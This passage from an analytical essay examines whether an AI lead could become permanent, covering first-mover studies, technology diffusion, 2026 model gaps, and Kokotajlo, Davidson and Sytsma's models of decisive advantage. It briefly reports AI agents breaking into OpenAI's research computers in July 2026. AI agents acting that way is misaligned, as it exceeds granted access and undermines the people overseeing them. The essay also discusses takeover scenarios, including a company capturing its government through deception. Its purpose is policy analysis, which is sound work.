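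These advantages tend to wear away. Lieberman and Montgomery, in *First-mover/pioneer strategies* (2012), write that knowledge leaks when staff change jobs, researchers publish papers, and rivals buy the product and take it apart. They cite studies from the 1980s by the economist Edwin Mansfield, who found that rivals tended to have detailed information about a new product within a year of its launch, and had copied 60 per cent of patented innovations within four years.

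Copying a technology also costs less than developing it first. Mansfield found that copying a patented innovation cost about 65 per cent of what the pioneer had spent. Followers benefit because the pioneer has already found out which designs fail and explained to customers what the product is for. If the first DNA printer cost 100 million dollars to develop, a rival with the same budget could copy it for about 65 million and spend the remaining 35 million improving it.

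Competitors also arrive sooner than they once did. Lieberman and Montgomery cite a study of 46 major products in which the average time before a competitor entered the market fell from nearly 33 years at the start of the twentieth century to 3.4 years for products introduced between 1967 and 1986.

A rival can also overtake the leader without copying anything. Digital Equipment Corporation prospered by selling minicomputers, which were smaller and cheaper than mainframes, but collapsed when customers moved to personal computers. Leaders are often slow to respond because the new product would take sales from their old one. Britain accepted a similar loss when it launched the *Dreadnought* and made its own older battleships obsolete.

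Samsung kept its lead in memory chips by being first with several successive generations. At the start of each generation it had few competitors and earned high profits, which it spent on being first with the next. But it is hard to say how much of Samsung's success came from being first, because the skills that got it there first would have helped it anyway.

### Companies that were first to sell

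Earlier studies had found a much larger advantage to being first than Golder and Tellis did. Most of them used a database in which managers described their own businesses, and in which pioneers held about 29 per cent of their markets. The database left out businesses that had failed. Managers of successful businesses may also have come to believe mistakenly that theirs had been pioneers, since managers described 52 per cent of the businesses that way, sometimes several in the same market.

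Golder and Tellis relied instead on magazines and books, written where possible while each market was developing. In the 1960s, for example, financial journalists described Howard Johnson's, not McDonald's, as a pioneer of franchising and the most strongly entrenched company in the restaurant business.

For 36 kinds of product, Golder and Tellis identified the first company to sell it and the "early leader", the company with the largest share when the market began to grow. They then checked how each had fared by about 1990:

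| | Pioneers in earlier studies | First to sell | Early leaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brand had disappeared | rarely counted | 47% | 8% |
| Average market share | 29% | 10% | 28% |
| Had the largest share | almost half | 11% | 53% |

Including failed pioneers accounts for about half of the drop from 29 to 10 per cent, since surviving pioneers had an average market share of 19 per cent. Golder and Tellis think most of the rest comes from identifying the real pioneers. Early leaders entered an average of 13 years after the pioneer, or five years for products introduced after the Second World War. Chux sold disposable nappies eleven years before Pampers, and MITS sold a personal computer six years before IBM.

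These figures don't prove that it is better to wait. Golder and Tellis classified companies as early leaders if they were already ahead when the market took off, so some of those companies' later success is built into the definition. A company that chooses to enter late may never become an early leader.

The results also depend on how researchers define markets. Golder and Tellis count Xerox as a latecomer to copying machines, nine years behind 3M. Lieberman and Montgomery object that Xerox pioneered copying onto plain paper, which they consider a separate market. Golder and Tellis had a good answer to this kind of objection. If researchers divide markets finely enough, every leader becomes the pioneer of something, and no evidence could count against a first-mover advantage. Their study did not measure profit, however. According to other research that Lieberman and Montgomery cite, pioneers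 are more profitable than followers for the first 12 to 14 years and less profitable after that.

Some leads last for decades. Of 25 brands that led their markets in 1923, 19 still led in 1983, but Golder and Tellis found that few of the 25 had been the first to sell their product. For the DNA printer, a much shorter lead might be enough to determine whether customers expect screening.

### How fast technologies spread between countries

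Technologies have usually taken longer to spread between countries than between companies. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) estimated when 166 countries adopted 15 technologies over the past two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, though newer technologies spread faster. Differences in adoption accounted for at least a quarter of the differences in income per person between countries.

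*How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, by Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, extended this work to 31 technologies in 139 countries and estimated the average delay at 41 years. The delay was 49 years for electricity, 14 for personal computers, 6 for the internet and 2 for 4G mobile networks. The newest figures probably exaggerate the trend towards shorter delays, because a country that takes thirty years to adopt 4G can't appear in the data yet. Fink and colleagues also left out 43 per cent of their estimates for individual countries as implausible or too imprecise.

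These averages include many countries that were never close to leading, so they are a poor measure of how far a leader is ahead of its nearest rival. They are more useful for showing that a country can have a technology for a long time without using it much. Fink and colleagues found that developing countries use the technologies they have adopted about 53 per cent as intensively as rich countries do, and cars only about 24 per cent as intensively. For 4G the figure is 135 per cent, partly because many developing countries skipped landlines for mobile networks.

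In *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found that gaps between countries in the use of a typical technology have closed by about 4 per cent a year. At that rate, a gap takes about 17 years to halve. They also found that the same countries tend to lead in one technology after another, which suggests that something about those countries helps them put new inventions to use.

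### Inventing a technology or spreading it

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argued that a country's rise depends more on spreading a general-purpose technology through its whole economy than on dominating the most important new industries of its time. Many earlier scholars had emphasized dominating those industries. A general-purpose technology is one, like electricity, that nearly every industry can use. Spreading it takes many ordinary engineers who can adapt it to farms, factories and offices, so Ding puts more weight on broad technical training than on a few brilliant inventors.

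For the late nineteenth century, he compares Germany with the United States. German chemists made many of the great discoveries of the period, and German companies dominated the chemical industry. But American companies applied basic chemical processes across many more industries. They also spread machine tools, which cut metal so precisely that workers could fit any part to any machine of the same model. American productivity surged, and the United States, not Germany, overtook Britain as the leading economy.

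Ding told ECIPE (2025), a Brussels think tank, that he was not offering a complete explanation of why countries become great powers. He asks how new technology made some countries more productive, assuming that technology drove their rise. This leaves room for exceptions such as the atomic bomb, which changed the balance of power without spreading through any country's economy.

*Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a roundtable on Ding's book, includes several objections to his theory. Daniel Drezner pointed out that people can recognise a general-purpose technology only after it has spread, which makes the theory hard to use in advance. David Kang questioned Ding's explanation of why Japan, which led in consumer electronics in the 1980s, never overtook the United States. Ding's explanation is that computers spread more widely through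 the American economy. Kang thinks Japan had too few people and, more importantly, was unwilling to make the economic reforms it needed. On population, Ding replied that Japan was a serious challenger, because its economy reached 71 per cent of the size of America's in the early 1990s. That is a fair reply, but it doesn't show that the spread of computers decided the outcome.

Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen raised the most serious problem for applying Ding's theory to AI when they asked whether AI might be different because it replaces workers and could drive its own spread. The theory depends on trained engineers being scarce. If AI systems could do the engineers' work, the country with the best systems could use them to install AI everywhere else, and inventing the technology first would matter much more than it did with electricity. Wei and Solingen offered no evidence that this would happen.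 Even with very capable AI, companies would need time to reorganise and build new factories, so the objection is stronger for office work than for manufacturing.

### AI leads in late 2026

Leads at the top of AI now last for weeks. Artificial Analysis, a company that independently tests AI models, combines their results on difficult tests into one index. On 28 October 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place, nine points above the company's previous model, although only selected users could try it. Three weeks later Google released Gemini 4 Neon, its fourth model in seven weeks. Artificial Analysis ranked it third, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, so Google had lost the lead in less than a month. The order also depended on the measure, because as a coding agent Neon scored about as well as Fable 5.2 at roughly half the cost per task.

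Other groups are further behind, and researchers often express the gap in months. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines dozens of tests into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and compares when leaders and followers reached similar scores. It has a separate index for cyber capabilities, such as finding and exploiting flaws in software. The UK's AI Security Institute has made its own estimate for cyber capabilities, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). Stanford University's AI Index compares test scores instead of dates, as Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) describes. These are their estimates:

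| Comparison | Measure | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese models behind American ones, since 2023 | Epoch AI, general index | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| Best Chinese model behind best American one, April 2026 | Stanford, reported by Caixin Global | 2.7% in performance |
| Open-weight models behind closed ones, January to May 2026 | Epoch AI, general index | 4 months on average, or 8 points |
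| Open-weight models behind closed ones, August 2026 | UK institute, reported by Semafor, cyber capabilities | 4 to 7 months |
| Open-weight models behind closed ones, October 2026 | Epoch AI, cyber index | 6 to 7 months |

The comparisons overlap because the best open-weight models are Chinese. Epoch AI put the gap between open and closed models at three months in October 2025. By May 2026, open-weight models had not caught up and may have fallen slightly further behind. They lag more in cyber capabilities than on the general index, which matters for the risk of cyberattacks. Stanford's figure of 2.7 per cent is consistent with a gap of several months, because when the best models already answer most questions on a test correctly, months of progress may add only a few points.

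Estimates in months also depend on the method, because companies release models at irregular intervals. Suppose the best American model scores 140 in January, a new one scores 150 in July, and a Chinese model scores 145 in August. Measuring from the January model gives a gap of seven months, which is too long because the Chinese model is better than that one. Measuring from the July model gives one month, which is too short because the Chinese model is worse. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the writer scaling01 prefers to draw a smooth line through each country's scores. A straight line between the two American models reaches 145 in April, so the gap is four months.

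*How far behind is open-source AI?* (June 2026) gives a low estimate of how far open-weight models trail closed ones. For each leading open-weight model, yaroslavvb looked up when a closed model had first scored at least as high on the Artificial Analysis index. The Chinese model GLM-5.2, with 51 points, was only 3.4 months behind by this measure. But the best closed model at the time, Claude Fable 5, had 60 points, and nobody could yet say how long an open-weight model would take to reach that score.

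All these leads are much shorter than the 3.4 years that makers of new products once had before a competitor appeared. But AI is now improving faster. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on Epoch's general index has risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as over the previous two years. So a four-month lead now covers nearly as much progress as an eight-month lead did before.

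The same things erode leads in AI as in other industries. Researchers change employers and publish papers, and followers can see which methods succeeded. Advanced chips are the clearest example of a scarce input that helps a leader stay ahead. A US rule of November 2026 makes it harder for Chinese companies to use these chips in data centres abroad.

### Models that outsiders cannot test

All of these estimates compare models that somebody outside the company can use. In November 2026, Axios reported that OpenAI and Anthropic both had internal models far more powerful than their public ones. If the leader keeps its best model to itself for longer than its rivals do, public tests understate its lead:

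real lead = public lead + time the leader holds back − time the follower holds back

The average gap between American and Chinese models is seven months, measured by release date. If American companies finished their best models six months before releasing them, and Chinese companies did so two months before, the real gap would be eleven months. If the delays were reversed, it would be three. Outsiders don't know the delays, which can change quickly. After OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, for example, the public rankings left out a model the company had already built and tested.

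Holding back a model also protects the lead. Once a model is on sale, rivals can train their own systems on its answers. A company that keeps the model internal gives up sales but prevents this. It can also use the model in its own research, so its lead may grow before anyone outside the company knows about it.

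## How a lead in AI could become permanent

A company that uses its best model to build a better one might pull further ahead of its rivals every month, whereas most technological leaders slowly lose ground. If this continued for long enough, the company or its government could gain what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, meaning the ability to dominate the world completely. A group might have this ability and choose not to use it. Many people doubt that any AI developer could gain such an advantage.

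### Whether gradual progress protects rivals

The usual reply to Bostrom is that technology rarely advances in sudden jumps. If AI improves gradually in many places, as machinery did in the Industrial Revolution, rivals can buy, copy or steal most of what the leader invents, and weaker groups can join forces against the leader. To stay ahead, a single project would have to invent more than the rest of the world combined.

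Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued that rivals would not be safe even if progress were gradual, because the leader only needs secrets that nobody else has. Suppose the rest of the world makes 100 discoveries a year and publishes them all, while the leader makes 12 and hides them. The leader can then use 112 discoveries, 12 more than anyone else.

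Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, then asked how long a lead would have to be. He judged that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the world as it had been 30 years earlier. As an example, he imagined the Germany of 1939 fighting everybody in 1910. If AI makes progress 10 to 100 times faster than in the Industrial Revolution, a lead of about four months to three years would give the same advantage as those 30 years. Leads of that length are fairly common, and he thought a company could keep its secrets for long enough. Soviet spies worked inside the Manhattan Project, yet the Soviet Union didn't test a bomb until four years after the United States. He put the chance that a single project could dominate at 30 per cent or more, even with gradual progress.

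Around the start of 2021, Kokotajlo wrote in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* that "my original argument was wrong". He had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. Suppose the leader has 30 secret ideas and its rival finds 10 a year, which gives the leader three years. If everyone's research speeds up tenfold, the rival finds 100 a year and catches up in under four months, unless the leader's stock of secrets has grown to 300. Faster progress shortens both the lead a group needs in order to dominate and the lead it has.

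Kokotajlo compared two identical cars accelerating onto a motorway. The distance between them grows, but a car that starts three seconds ahead stays three seconds ahead. A lead in AI behaves this way if every project relies only on its own secrets. If most of the leader's progress comes from public discoveries, the lead in seconds shrinks, as if a strong wind were pushing both cars. So a lead is more likely to last if the leader's own work drives most of its progress. Kokotajlo guessed that doing 30 per cent of the important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably be enough for a company.

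Kokotajlo still believed that short leads could be decisive when progress is fast. Christiano agreed that a major country might pull far enough ahead to win a war easily, but doubted that a company could. Kokotajlo replied that a company might gain control of its government from inside, with AI-assisted lobbying and some dishonesty, and so would not have to fight it.

### Outgrowing the rest of the world

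A country might also come to dominate through economic growth, without fighting anyone. Tom Davidson explored this possibility in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). Economies have recently grown roughly exponentially, so if two countries grow at the same rate, one with eight times the other's output keeps that ratio. Davidson expects this to change once AI and robots can do nearly all work. A country could then use its output to make more AI and robot workers, which would produce more output, and larger economies would grow faster than smaller ones. He notes that most economists don't expect such an acceleration.

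His simplest version uses this formula:

output after t years = Y / (1 − k × Y × t)

Here Y is the country's starting output and k is how strongly size speeds up growth. If k is 0.01 and two countries start with outputs of 2 and 1, the larger has three times the output of the smaller after 25 years, six times after 40 and 51 times after 49. Yet the smaller country always needs exactly 50 years to reach the larger one's current output. A lead can therefore stay the same length in time, as with Kokotajlo's cars, while the difference in power becomes enormous.

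This version leaves out trade. Countries that trade freely grow more like a single economy, so the United States, with about a quarter of world output, could not outgrow the other three quarters. A country or bloc would need to start with more than half of world output, which Davidson thinks is plausible. Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and he estimates that a similar rise would give the United States about 70 per cent. (American output is now about a third of everyone else's, and an eightfold rise in that ratio would make the American share 8/11, or 73 per cent.) The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

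A bloc that stopped trading with everyone else would lose the machines and materials it can't make itself. But if the break cut everyone's output to a third, the bloc would still produce more than half of the total. Davidson adds that when an economy doubles every year or faster, a government may think dominance is worth a brief loss.

Davidson takes copying much more seriously. Other countries can copy technologies that the leader had to discover, which is how Japan and China grew so fast in the twentieth century. American AI companies would also compete to sell their services abroad, because most of the world's factories and workers are there. An American system might show German workers how to build advanced robots, and Germany would then have those robots. The American government would have to block many profitable sales to prevent this. Davidson concludes that the leading country could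 probably outgrow the rest, but only with a large and well-coordinated effort to stop technology from spreading. He thinks a group of allies shutting out authoritarian countries is most likely to make that effort.

In the comments on the LessWrong copy of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, Kokotajlo objected that engineers who take a foreign product apart work at human speed. If the leader's AI makes progress 100 times faster than people can, whatever the engineers copy will be obsolete before they finish. Davidson answered that AI should speed up copying as much as inventing. Kokotajlo was imagining a world where only the leader has superintelligence, while Davidson assumed that other countries would have good AI too, some of it bought from the leader.

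Davidson then accepted that rivals might not be able to close a six-month lead by copying the leader during a software intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems improve AI software faster and faster without more hardware. But he expected software progress to eventually slow and let other countries catch up, unless the leader already had most of the world's useful factories and machines. He also pointed out that a company such as the chip-machine maker ASML could refuse the leader's terms and wait six months for the runner-up. Kokotajlo thought that a superintelligent rival would find a way round ASML. They disagree mainly about how fast AI could build physical things, and nobody has evidence about that yet.

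Davidson also considered whether a single company could outgrow the rest of the world. It would need more than the roughly $400 trillion of physical capital that everyone else owns. A company that started with $1 trillion and doubled its capital every month would have $512 trillion after nine months. Davidson first expected capital to double about once a year after AGI, which would be far too slow, but he later thought faster doubling was more plausible after a software intelligence explosion. He still considered the scenario unlikely.

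A country that outgrew the rest might still lose its lead once it reached the limits of technology and stopped growing, because others could then catch up. Davidson suggested such a country could make its lead permanent by claiming resources in space. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, so whoever controlled the rest would be far richer than anyone confined to it. But it is unclear whether a country with 60 per cent of world output could claim much more than 60 per cent of those resources.

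### RAND's model of a widening lead

Davidson treats growth and copying in separate steps. Tobias Sytsma combined them in one model in *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026), written for RAND, an American research organisation. He defines a decisive economic advantage as a lead that economic feedback keeps widening until the follower can no longer restore the balance.

The model has a leader and a follower, which can be countries or blocs. It tracks the technology gap (whose AI is better), the deployment gap (whose economy uses AI more widely) and the hardware gap (who has more chips, data centres and power to run it). Sytsma measures each gap as a logarithm, so 0 means equality, 0.7 means the leader has about twice as much, and 4.6 means 100 times as much. Doubling a gap turns a twofold lead into a fourfold one.

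After the initial head start has faded, the gaps change each year as follows:

change in technology gap = λx × technology gap + β × deployment gap

change in deployment gap = ρ × technology gap + λz × deployment gap

change in hardware gap = μ × income gap + λh × hardware gap

The three λs describe how each gap changes by itself. A negative value means the gap shrinks as the follower copies and invests. At −0.14, for example, it halves in about five years. A positive λx means the technology gap widens by itself, because better AI helps the leader improve its AI further. The leader also learns from using AI on a large scale (β), better AI encourages wider use (ρ), and a richer leader can buy more hardware (μ). When hardware is scarce, the leader can't use more AI than its hardware can run, so the hardware gap replaces the deployment gap in the first line.

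A lead can keep widening for three reasons. The simplest is that the technology improves itself. If it does (λx is above 0), the lead widens whether hardware is plentiful or scarce, for any values of the other parameters that Sytsma considers.

The lead can also widen when every gap would shrink if left alone. Write T for the technology gap and D for the deployment gap, and ignore the minus signs on λx and λz. T grows if β × D is larger than λx × T, which means that D/T has to be above λx/β. D grows if ρ × T is larger than λz × D, so D/T has to be below ρ/λz. Both can grow together only if λx/β is smaller than ρ/λz, or:

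β × ρ > λx × λz

Sytsma calls this the development flywheel. The leader uses more AI, learns from using it, improves it, and so finds more uses for it.

The flywheel needs plentiful hardware. When hardware is scarce, the leader can still spend its extra income on more machines, learn from running AI on them and earn more. With investors quick to fund growth, the income gap is the technology gap plus the hardware gap, and the same reasoning gives a different condition:

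β × μ > λx × (λh + μ)

Sytsma illustrates the model with several settings. In the "scaling wall", leads fade quickly and feedback is weak. The "development flywheel" setting also has leads that fade fairly quickly, but using AI and improving it strongly reinforce each other. The "stable gap" lies in between. This is how the two conditions apply to them:

| Setting | λx, λz and λh (each) | β | ρ | μ | Plentiful hardware: β × ρ against λx × λz | Scarce hardware: β × μ against λx × (λh + μ) |
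|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling wall | −0.25 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.005 < 0.0625, lead shrinks | 0.0005 < 0.06, lead shrinks |
| Stable gap | −0.15 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.08 > 0.0225, lead widens | 0.01 < 0.015, lead shrinks |
| Development flywheel | −0.2 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.81 > 0.04, lead widens | 0.09 > 0.02, lead widens |

The gap is stable only because hardware is scarce. If the leader had all the chips it could use, its lead would widen. Scarcity may not protect the follower for long either, because raising μ from 0.05 to just above 0.064 would reverse the result. Even without that change, the gap takes about 32 years to halve, so for the follower the lead would be almost the same as a permanent one.

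Scarce hardware also slows the feedback loop but doesn't stop it. With these numbers, the gaps eventually double about once a year if hardware is plentiful and about every four and a half years if it is scarce.

### What the simulations found

Nobody knows the values of these numbers, so Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with random values. He gave the leader a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months and counted how often its income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years. If the two start with equal incomes, the leader's economy has to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster to reach that ratio in 20 years. A leader with 100 times the follower's income that spends a tenth of it on hardware is spending ten times the follower's entire income.

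He ran half the simulations with fast capital, meaning that investment quickly follows productivity, and half with slow capital, where it builds up gradually out of savings:

| Capital | Head start | Lead shrinks | Lead widens but stays below 100-fold | Lead reaches 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 3 months | 20.4% | 33.8% | 45.8% |
| Fast | 24 months | 21.6% | 16.4% | 62.0% |
| Slow | 3 months | 23.6% | 37.6% | 38.8% |
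| Slow | 24 months | 20.2% | 21.4% | 58.4% |

A longer head start hardly affects whether the lead shrinks, because that depends on the feedback rather than the lead's size. But it makes a widening lead larger from the start, so more runs reach 100-fold in time. In the runs where the lead widened but stayed below 100-fold, the leader was on average only about 30 per cent richer than the follower after 20 years.

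Technology was self-improving in 1,942 (96 per cent) of the 2,024 runs that reached a 100-fold lead. Spending on hardware drove 80 of the others, and the flywheel drove only two, because a leader that keeps using more AI usually runs short of machines. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma's summary for general readers, gives a median time to a 100-fold lead of about 10 years with self-improving technology and 14.5 years without it. The fastest runs took about three years.

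### Why the shares are not probabilities

The percentages in the table depend heavily on the values that Sytsma chose to try, so the 62 per cent figure shouldn't be read as the chance that a leader with a two-year head start gains overwhelming dominance. He drew λx evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, and 62.5 per cent of that range is above 0. Most of the runs therefore assume self-improving technology from the start, and the model can't show how likely such technology is.

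The results are more useful when split by whether the technology improves itself. An even draw gives about 2,500 runs with self-improving technology and 1,500 without it. About 78 per cent of the runs with it reached a 100-fold lead, compared with about 5 per cent of those without it. Someone who accepts Sytsma's other ranges but thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that λx is above 0 should expect a 100-fold lead in about 13 per cent of cases. At a 90 per cent chance, they should expect one in about 70 per cent.

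The upper limit of 0.50 for λx is also doubtful. Sytsma used an estimate that software progress has the same effect as doubling computing power every six months, and assumed that automated research would make this progress four times as fast. He then assumed that half of it matters for the technology gap and that the leader keeps a quarter of the resulting advantage, which gives about 0.53 a year. But this figure is a fixed amount added to the gap each year, while λx in the model multiplies the existing gap. The two agree only when the leader's technology is about 2.7 times as good as the follower's. A λx of 0.50 produces less growth than the estimate implies when the gap is smaller than this, and more when it is larger.

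Sytsma had even less evidence for β and ρ. He found no historical precedent for either, so he tested the full range from 0 to 1. The model also holds every parameter constant for 20 years. He notes that if followers caught up faster as the gap grew, a lead that widens without limit in the model might instead level off at a very large size.

### Whether a follower could respond in time

Sytsma then reran the simulations that had reached a 100-fold lead, letting the follower respond once the leader was five times as rich. One response, denial, restricts the leader's chips and supply chains and slows its research. Strong denial prevented a 100-fold lead in 11.5 per cent of the runs with self-improving technology and 92.8 per cent of the runs without it. For weak denial, the figures were 3.0 and 30.1 per cent. Containment, which mainly keeps the leader's AI out of other countries' markets, was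 much less effective. Even strong containment prevented such a lead in only 0.8 and 19.3 per cent of these runs, respectively.

The difference depends partly on how Sytsma defined denial. Strong denial lowers λx by only 0.06, while the self-improving runs have λx values of up to 0.50, so in most of them the technology still improves itself. A policy that could halt the leader's research, if one exists, would do better. The figure of 92.8 per cent comes from only about 80 runs.

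In the summary, Sytsma advises followers that weak action taken early works better than strong action taken later. This advice best fits the runs with self-improvement, where strong denial succeeded about a quarter of the time if the follower acted early, and success fell quickly with delay. In the other runs, however, strong denial prevented about three times as many extreme leads as weak denial begun at the same point.

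### What the model leaves out

Sytsma assumes that the leader can build AGI that does what the leader wants and stays under control, so no failure of control can slow the leader down in the model. In practice, a leader that lost control of its AI might have no advantage to keep, and even a lesser failure can delay it. In July 2026, AI agents broke into OpenAI's research computers. The company then stopped one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026).

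Sytsma's argument also leaves out alliances and war. Several countries behind the leader might pool their chips and research, or a third country might sell hardware to both sides. A government that expected to fall permanently behind might attack the leader's data centres while it still could. Income is also a poor measure of military strength, because a country with enough nuclear weapons could deter an enemy 100 times as rich. Davidson set military action aside too, so neither argument shows that economic dominance would amount to a decisive strategic advantage.

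The model also has no surprise breakthroughs, so a follower can catch up slowly but never leap ahead with a better idea. It assumes that AI can replace people in every job. When Sytsma relaxed this second assumption, a permanent lead was still possible, but a gap in the use of AI could take longer to become a gap in income.

### Whether AI is already speeding up AI research

The most important number in the model is λx, so evidence that AI is improving AI matters a great deal. OpenAI published two sets of figures in the autumn of 2026.

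OpenAI reported in September that by mid-August its AI agents were doing 3.1 workdays of work for every workday by a human researcher. Until June they had done less than one. In a November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), the company estimated that agents working alone now completed 46 per cent of the tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March, and 35 per cent of those that would take four to eight hours, up from 13 per cent.

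OpenAI's researchers are also using agents much more. At list prices, the median researcher used $2,400 worth a day in October, 62 per cent more than in September, and one in ten used at least $23,000 worth. But OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they give the agents as the models improved, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT. Better models may therefore explain only part of the rise in success.

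These figures show that OpenAI uses AI a great deal in its research, but they don't measure how much faster the research goes. If agents did a quarter of a company's research instantly and the rest went at its old speed, the research would be only about a third faster (1/0.75). In a survey of OpenAI's researchers, the median answer was that a team would give up 40 per cent of its staff to keep its coding agents for three months. That makes 60 people with agents worth about 100 without them, or roughly 1.7 times as much work per person. This estimate of the speed-up is crude, but it is well below the fourfold acceleration behind Sytsma's upper limit.

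Other parts of the research process also hold it back. OpenAI wrote in September that overall progress would probably not keep up with its measures of agent use, because the tasks hardest to automate take up more and more of researchers' time. Computing power is limited too. Agents succeeded at 79 per cent of the jobs monitoring a training run, but only 25 per cent of those writing the code that runs finished models.

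Progress seems to be a little faster. According to the iXBT article, the best models have improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on OpenAI's internal version of Epoch AI's index, compared with Epoch AI's own figure of 14 points a year since late 2024. That would be a rise of about 17 per cent, though the two versions of the index may differ and the periods overlap. Over part of 2026, agent work per researcher rose elevenfold. The article also reports that researchers still credited people with most of the main ideas behind OpenAI's latest models, although some who worked on the earliest stage of training had developed ideas with the company's coding agent.

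The effect could grow as agents take over more of the work. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) accept that self-improving AI could in principle grow faster than exponentially. They expect practical limits to slow this growth eventually, but nobody knows when, because the automation of AI research "has only just begun".

λx concerns the gap between the leader and the follower, so faster research alone doesn't make it positive. OpenAI and Anthropic both have capable agents, so both may speed up without either pulling away. A developer without comparable agents could fall behind, but the measured gaps between developers are still only months. The clearest sign of a positive λx would be a steadily growing lead for the company with the best agents. Outsiders might miss it if that company kept its best models to itself.

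## Whether to race, deter rivals or slow down together

A government that believes an AI lead could become permanent has reason to want one and to fear that a rival will gain it first. Racing makes the government more likely to win but also makes catastrophe more likely. Made-up numbers can illustrate how to weigh these two effects.

Suppose our country and a rival are equally likely to build superintelligence first, and there is a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe whoever does. If we race, our chance of being first rises from 50 to 70 per cent, and the chance of catastrophe rises from 10 to 20 per cent. Count a catastrophe as 0 and our own safe success as 1, and let v be the value to us of a rival's safe success. We can then expect:

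if we don't race: 0.9 × (0.5 + 0.5v) = 0.45 + 0.45v

if we race: 0.8 × (0.7 + 0.3v) = 0.56 + 0.24v

Racing is better if 0.11 is greater than 0.21v, which means v is below about 0.52. Someone should race if they think a rival's safe success would be a quarter as good as our own, but not if they think it would be three quarters as good.

The threshold moves a long way if only the danger from racing changes:

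| Chance of catastrophe if we race | Racing is better if v is below |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1 |
| 15% | 0.74 |
| 20% | 0.52 |
| 25% | 0.33 |
| 30% | 0.17 |
| 36% | just under 0 |

Two people can therefore agree about how bad a Chinese victory would be and still disagree about racing, because one expects racing to add 5 points of risk and the other expects 20. Much of the dispute is about these two quantities, and nobody has measured either.

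In the last row, racing makes sense only if a rival's success would be worse than a catastrophe. Some people thought this way during the Cold War, when the slogan was "Better dead than Red". In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) fear that officials in an AI race could accept a double-digit risk of losing control for the same reason. They contrast this with the risk of igniting the atmosphere that Arthur Compton considered acceptable for the first atomic test, which was three in a million.

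### Winning first and spending the lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner, Trammell's co-author and a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for racing in 2024. He expected superintelligence to give its owners "complete dominance" over everyone else (quoted in Katzke and Futerman, *The Manhattan Trap*, 2024), and he wanted the United States and its allies to get it before China. He argued that a comfortable lead would let them slow down at the most dangerous point to work on safety, which a country only weeks ahead could not risk. Later that year a commission that advises Congress recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI.

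If using the lead for safety research cuts the risk from 20 to 15 per cent, the threshold for v rises from 0.52 to 0.74, so many more people should favour racing. But how far the risk falls depends on how fast safety research progresses. Suppose the leader is seven months ahead, the average American lead over China since 2023, and uses all of that time for safety research. If the risk falls by 10 per cent a year, as in the example from Binder's model, it drops from 20 to about 19 per cent. If the risk halves every 2.9 months, as in the forecasts Gan used, it drops to under 4 per cent.

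The leader also has to be willing to stop. After meeting Xi Jinping in September 2026, President Trump said that the United States led China by at least a year and was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Most independent estimates put the lead at less than a year, and Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggests that it could grow to nine months. Trump treats the lead as something to protect and has shown no sign of wanting to use it to slow down.

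Anthropic's chief executive defends a different version, in which developers use the lead to start slowing down now. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. But he doesn't want China to overtake the democracies while they slow down. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he would prevent this by restricting chip sales and protecting American models from theft and copying.

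In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei adds that a leading company can improve its rivals' behaviour. When recruits choose Anthropic for a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then take more interest in it. He admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that by racing, Anthropic leads others to race as well, and that it could set the same example from second place. Amodei concedes that the method also works from behind, though less well. That weakens the case for being first, but a company may still need to be near the front for its rivals to care what it does.

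### Denying rivals the chips

A country can also improve its chance of being first by slowing its rivals down. If chip controls raised our chance from 50 to 70 per cent and left the risk of catastrophe at 10 per cent, they would be worthwhile for anybody who prefers our success to a rival's. The top row of the table shows this case.

American controls have had a large gap, because Chinese companies that could not lawfully buy the most advanced chips could apparently rent time on them abroad. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of American AI chips as sales to China fell.

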